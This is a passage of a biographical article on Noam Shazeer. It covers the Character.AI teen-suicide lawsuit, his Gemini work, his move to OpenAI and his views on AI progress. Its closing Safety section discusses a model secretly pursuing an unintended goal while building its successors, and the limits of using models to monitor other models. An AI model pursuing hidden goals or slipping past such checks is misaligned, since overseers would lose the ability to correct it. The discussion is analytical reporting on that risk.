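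Garcia argues that the app was defective because it imitated people so closely. Characters stuttered, appeared to be typing and in many cases insisted that they were real. The app's store rating was for ages 12 and up until August 2024. Character.AI responded that it cared deeply about its users' safety and wanted to provide a space that was "engaging and safe", according to a news report republished by Value the Markets.

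On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) therefore contains no finding that the app caused Sewell's death.

| Question | Garcia | Defendants | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
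| Can a Florida court try the founders? | Yes, because the company was in effect an extension of them | No, Florida has no jurisdiction over them | Left open until Garcia had gathered more evidence |
| Can Google be liable? | Yes, it supplied technology and computing power and knew the dangers | No, it neither made nor distributed the app | The claims can proceed |
| Does free speech law bar the case? | No, a chatbot's output isn't speech | Yes, users have a right to receive it | The company can invoke its users' rights, but the judge was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage" |
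| Did the defendants intentionally inflict emotional distress? | Yes | No | Dismissed, because the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough |

MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability survived. Garcia had agreed to drop Alphabet as a defendant.

The ruling on jurisdiction mattered most for Shazeer. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules gave a Florida court no power over him. She relied on an exception for owners who control a company so completely that it has no real existence of its own and who misuse it for an improper purpose. Her complaint alleges that he and De Freitas personally wrote and designed much of the language model, that they formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, and that the 2024 deal left only "a shell of a company". The founders hadn't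 realized that she was relying on this exception, so their sworn statements on jurisdiction didn't address it. The judge didn't decide whether the allegations were true. She let Garcia look for evidence and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days.

The case against Google depended on the same history. The judge wrote that it wouldn't be enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the founders had first built the model at Google, and that the app couldn't have run without Google's chips.

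FIRE, a free speech organization, criticized the ruling on speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The judge had objected that the defendants compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining how they were alike.

### Settlements and rules for minors

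Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas before her case reached a jury. A court filing of January 7, 2026, disclosed the agreement, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases about harm to young people. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as settlements "in principle". The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

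A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and the Florida court never decided whether the app was defective, whether Shazeer was personally responsible for anything, or whether a chatbot's words count as speech.

Character.AI made its main changes for minors after Shazeer left. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18, along with parental controls. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories, and adults could still chat with the characters.

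The company appointed Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, as its chief executive in June 2025. Kentucky's attorney general sued it over harm to children in the same month that the settlements became public.

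## What has he done at Gemini and OpenAI, and what does he expect of AI?

Shazeer spent almost two years as one of three technical leads of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He was also a vice president of engineering, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. 9to5Google reported that his LinkedIn profile dates the job from August 2024.

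Published accounts include little about how the three divided the work. The Decoder writes that Google wanted Shazeer and De Freitas back to improve its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to the summary in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026), The Information, a technology news site, described him as a lead on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Gemini was already using his earlier research when he returned. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro six months before, and Dean told Patel that the model was a mixture of experts.

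### How he described the work

Shazeer talked about running Gemini in his interview with Patel. The interview came out in February 2025, but they must have recorded it in December 2024, because Dean mentioned that the NeurIPS conference had taken place "last week".

In Shazeer's account, researchers first invent improvements on their own, using a small and simple code base. His dream is to have an idea in the morning, code it and see first results the same day, which is possible only at small scale. The team then tries the promising ideas on larger models and finally combines them. About half the time, he said, they don't combine well. The leads also have to keep the system simple, while every researcher wants his own invention included.

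Faults get harder to find as models grow. Bad data, a bug or numbers stored with too little precision may make the model slightly worse without causing a visible error. Some bugs make it better, and the team learns something new from them.

Shazeer also had to help decide who got chips. At Google Brain, everyone had one credit of computing power and could pool it with colleagues. Gemini allocated chips mostly from the top down, which he thought had led to more collaboration and less duplicated work. But under that system, hundreds of groups tell a lead that their work is going well and deserves more chips, and few have a reason to admit that an idea has failed. He wanted a mixture of the two systems.

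### Gemini's rise and its delays

Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Gemini 3 beat all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, describes Shazeer as credited with a key part in closing the gap with ChatGPT, but doesn't specify what he did. No published account ties a particular feature of these models to him.

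Google then fell behind again. In May 2026 it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June, but by August 10 it still hadn't. Engineers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding. Shazeer was one of Gemini's leads at the time, but Nolan's sources don't say what Shazeer thought of those priorities. His responsibility for the delays is therefore as unclear as his responsibility for Gemini 3's success.

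In *Google's $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company's Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts* (2025), The Information reported that Shazeer had argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about transgender identity, the Gaza conflict and other topics. In one post, he wrote that he did not believe people have an attribute called gender. Google deleted his posts.

### The move to OpenAI

According to The Information, OpenAI told its staff on June 17, 2026, that Shazeer was joining. He confirmed it on X that evening, writing that he was excited to work with OpenAI's "exceptional team" and proud of what he and his colleagues had built at Google. "It was a difficult decision to move on," he added. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who replied that Shazeer was "one of the people I have most wanted to work with" since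 the company began, and added, "Only took 10 years." Google told Reuters it was grateful for Shazeer's "meaningful contributions".

Shazeer leads research on model architecture at OpenAI. The Information reported that his work aims to find new architectures and develop the Transformer further. Neither company disclosed the terms of the move or his start date, according to The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. It is unclear what he has worked on there since, or whether any model OpenAI has released contains his work.

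He gave no reason for leaving in his announcement. Other people have offered several:

- DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan explained the departures of that summer by aggressive recruiting, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public.
- Axios adds access to computing power and trust in a company's leaders as things that top researchers consider in general.
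- The Next Web suggests that the attraction of a company at the frontier can outweigh even a very large financial reason to stay.

Money seems a weaker explanation for Shazeer's move than for those of most of his colleagues, since he had reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the 2024 deal. Frustration is a plausible motive, but the missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro are poor evidence for it, because the June deadline hadn't yet passed when he announced his move.

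Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by as much as 7 percent the following Monday. In *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis responded that DeepMind had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. In August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left to found a start-up, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). By then, at least two of Gemini's three technical leads had left within two months.

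### From "Not yet" to a hundredfold economy

Shazeer had been interested in AI since graduate school. A friend's New Year's resolution for 2000 was to live to see the year 3000, by inventing AI, and Shazeer thought it sounded like a good idea. But while he ran Character.AI, he said little to suggest that he saw artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal or a danger. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. In 2023 he told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Character.AI, that he was "not yet" afraid AGI would destroy the world. In 2024 he told Fortune that he didn't particularly care about AGI in the sense of a system that does everything a person can.

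He sounded quite different with Patel, who described two possible futures. In one, AI improves slowly over two decades and people correct mistakes as they go. In the other, AI speeds up its own development and goes from a fairly good researcher to superhuman intelligence within about two years. "I've stopped cleaning my garage because I'm waiting for the robots," Shazeer replied, and said he was probably closer to the second view. He answered "Quite possibly" when Patel asked whether AI's abilities might explode near the level of human intelligence.

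The change may be partly due to the questions, since Patel pressed him on rapid progress for much of the interview. Shazeer's job had also changed, from selling a chatbot to building Google's most capable models. His indifference to AGI in 2024 could still be consistent with what he told Patel. He called language modeling the best problem in the world because it is simple to state, has almost unlimited training data, and is "AI complete", meaning that a system good enough at it could do nearly anything. Someone who believes this can work on predicting text and expect general ability to follow.

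When Patel asked how much computing power AI would need in 2030, Shazeer reasoned that people would spend some fraction of world economic output on it. He then made his most extreme forecast, that output would "almost certainly" grow a hundredfold because of all the artificial engineers working to improve things. He expected that by then there would probably be unlimited energy and millions or billions of robots to build data centers. Dean said he wasn't sure he agreed completely.

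World output grows by about 3 percent a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes about 156 years. To grow that much by the end of 2030, the economy would have had to more than double every year from the time of the interview. Shazeer was thinking aloud and may not have meant the date strictly. Still, even with cheap engineering, factories and power plants would take time to build. Dean said in the same interview that manufacturing alone takes three to five months for an advanced chip once the design is ready.

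### Cheap thinking

Shazeer gave a more careful argument for using more computation at inference, when a trained model answers questions. He estimated that one arithmetic operation costs about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. A very large model might need a trillion (10¹²) operations per token, so a dollar would buy about a million tokens.

A paperback provides about 10,000 tokens per dollar, so by this estimate a language model is 100 times cheaper than a book. Shazeer estimated that it is 10,000 times cheaper than a customer support agent and at least a million times cheaper than a software engineer. A company could therefore use much more computation on each answer, at many times the cost, and still charge far less than a person would. He expected much of the progress in the very near future to come from this extra computation.

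What he described had already begun by September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. His figures cover only arithmetic, but his own work on multi-query attention showed that memory can be the larger problem when a model generates text.

He also guessed that each doubling of what someone spends on an AI assistant might make it 5 to 10 IQ points smarter. On that guess, going from $10 to $160 a day, which is four doublings, would add 20 to 40 points. Since each similar gain requires doubling the spending again, the extra spending makes most sense where a slightly better answer is worth a lot, as in research.

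Shazeer also did not think that a shortage of text would stop progress. He noted that a person has seen about a billion tokens, while Dean spoke of training models on tens of trillions. Shazeer took this as a sign that models could learn more from the same data. He argued that mathematics needs no outside data and that a program can get good at chess by playing itself with only the rules, so perhaps a language model could become smarter by talking to itself. However, the rules of chess determine who won, and most subjects have no comparable way to judge a result.

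### A million automated researchers

Shazeer told Patel that even a brilliant idea in machine learning has about a 2 percent chance of working. The remedy is to try many ideas. If 100 ideas each have a 2 percent chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Automated researchers could try thousands or millions. Patel suggested that this might produce a breakthrough as important as the Transformer every year or even every day, and Shazeer said, "Maybe. Sounds potentially good."

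"The one thing that doesn't speed up is experiments at the largest scale," he said. A lab can afford only one full-size training run at a time, so it has nothing to compare the result with, and a group of experts has to study the model to work out why it does or doesn't work.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model takes a year to develop, with nine months of small experiments and a three-month final run. If automated researchers made the experiments 100 times faster, that stage would take under three days. The whole process would still take a little over three months, so it would be only about four times faster.

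The limit affects how often a new generation arrives more than how much better each one is. With thousands of good ideas to choose from instead of dozens, each final run could bring a larger improvement. Dean said that better algorithms, data and architecture contribute at least as much to each generation as hardware and scale do. Automated researchers could also find ways to shorten the final run.

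That depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large ones, and Shazeer's own experience gives reasons to doubt it. If improvements fail to combine half the time, someone has to test the combinations, and ten improvements that each work alone can be combined in more than a thousand ways. In a 2021 comparison of Transformer changes, Shazeer and his colleagues found that most of them brought no meaningful improvement in a common code base. More ideas will help only if small experiments can pick out the few that still work at full size. His hopes for automated research are compatible with his remark about large experiments, but together they make a large speed-up more plausible than a breakthrough every day.

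AI's ability to do research has improved since that interview. In July 2026 The Information reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, considered the company's GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. OpenAI aims to automate AI research by 2028. Shazeer's job there is to search for new architectures, which is the kind of work he expected automated researchers to speed up.

### Safety

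Patel worried most about mistakes that nobody could correct. A company that trains an ordinary model badly can fix the next one. But if a model that helps build its successors is secretly pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, the result might be millions of copies of a system as capable as Dean or Shazeer, all working toward that goal. Shazeer replied that developers have to be "more and more careful" as their systems become more powerful, which was a more cautious answer than he had given in 2023.

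Dean called safety an engineering problem and pointed to aircraft software, which engineers have learned to develop safely. Patel replied that nobody leaves a Boeing 737 alone with a computer for a couple of years and gets back version 1,000.

Shazeer proposed having language models check the output of language models, because analyzing text seems easier than generating it. He believed this would solve many of the problems of control. He also thought companies had a commercial reason to get good at it, since safety often limits what they can release.

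Patel objected that AI would eventually write much of the code for the checking models and help train them. Dean answered that AI could explore research ideas, but a person should decide which changes go into the main code. Shazeer returned to checking and said that people also find it easier to recognize something than to produce it.

Shazeer's principle works well where a fault is visible. It is easier to spot an insult than to write a good essay, and easier to check a proof than to find one. The principle works less well for code that looks right but has a hidden flaw. Earlier in the same interview, Shazeer said that faults in a large training run can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. Those faults are accidental, and nobody has tried to hide them. A checking model might also miss the same flaws as the model it checks if the two were trained in much the same way.

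Patel had also warned earlier of "a million evil Jeff Deans". Responding to the phrase near the end of the discussion, Shazeer said he opposed using AI to create a million evil software engineers, because that would hurt others. But he thought companies should rule out as few uses as possible, since the goal is to empower people. He had favored the same freedom for users at Character.AI. His answer addressed people misusing an obedient system, although Patel had asked about a system that doesn't obey.
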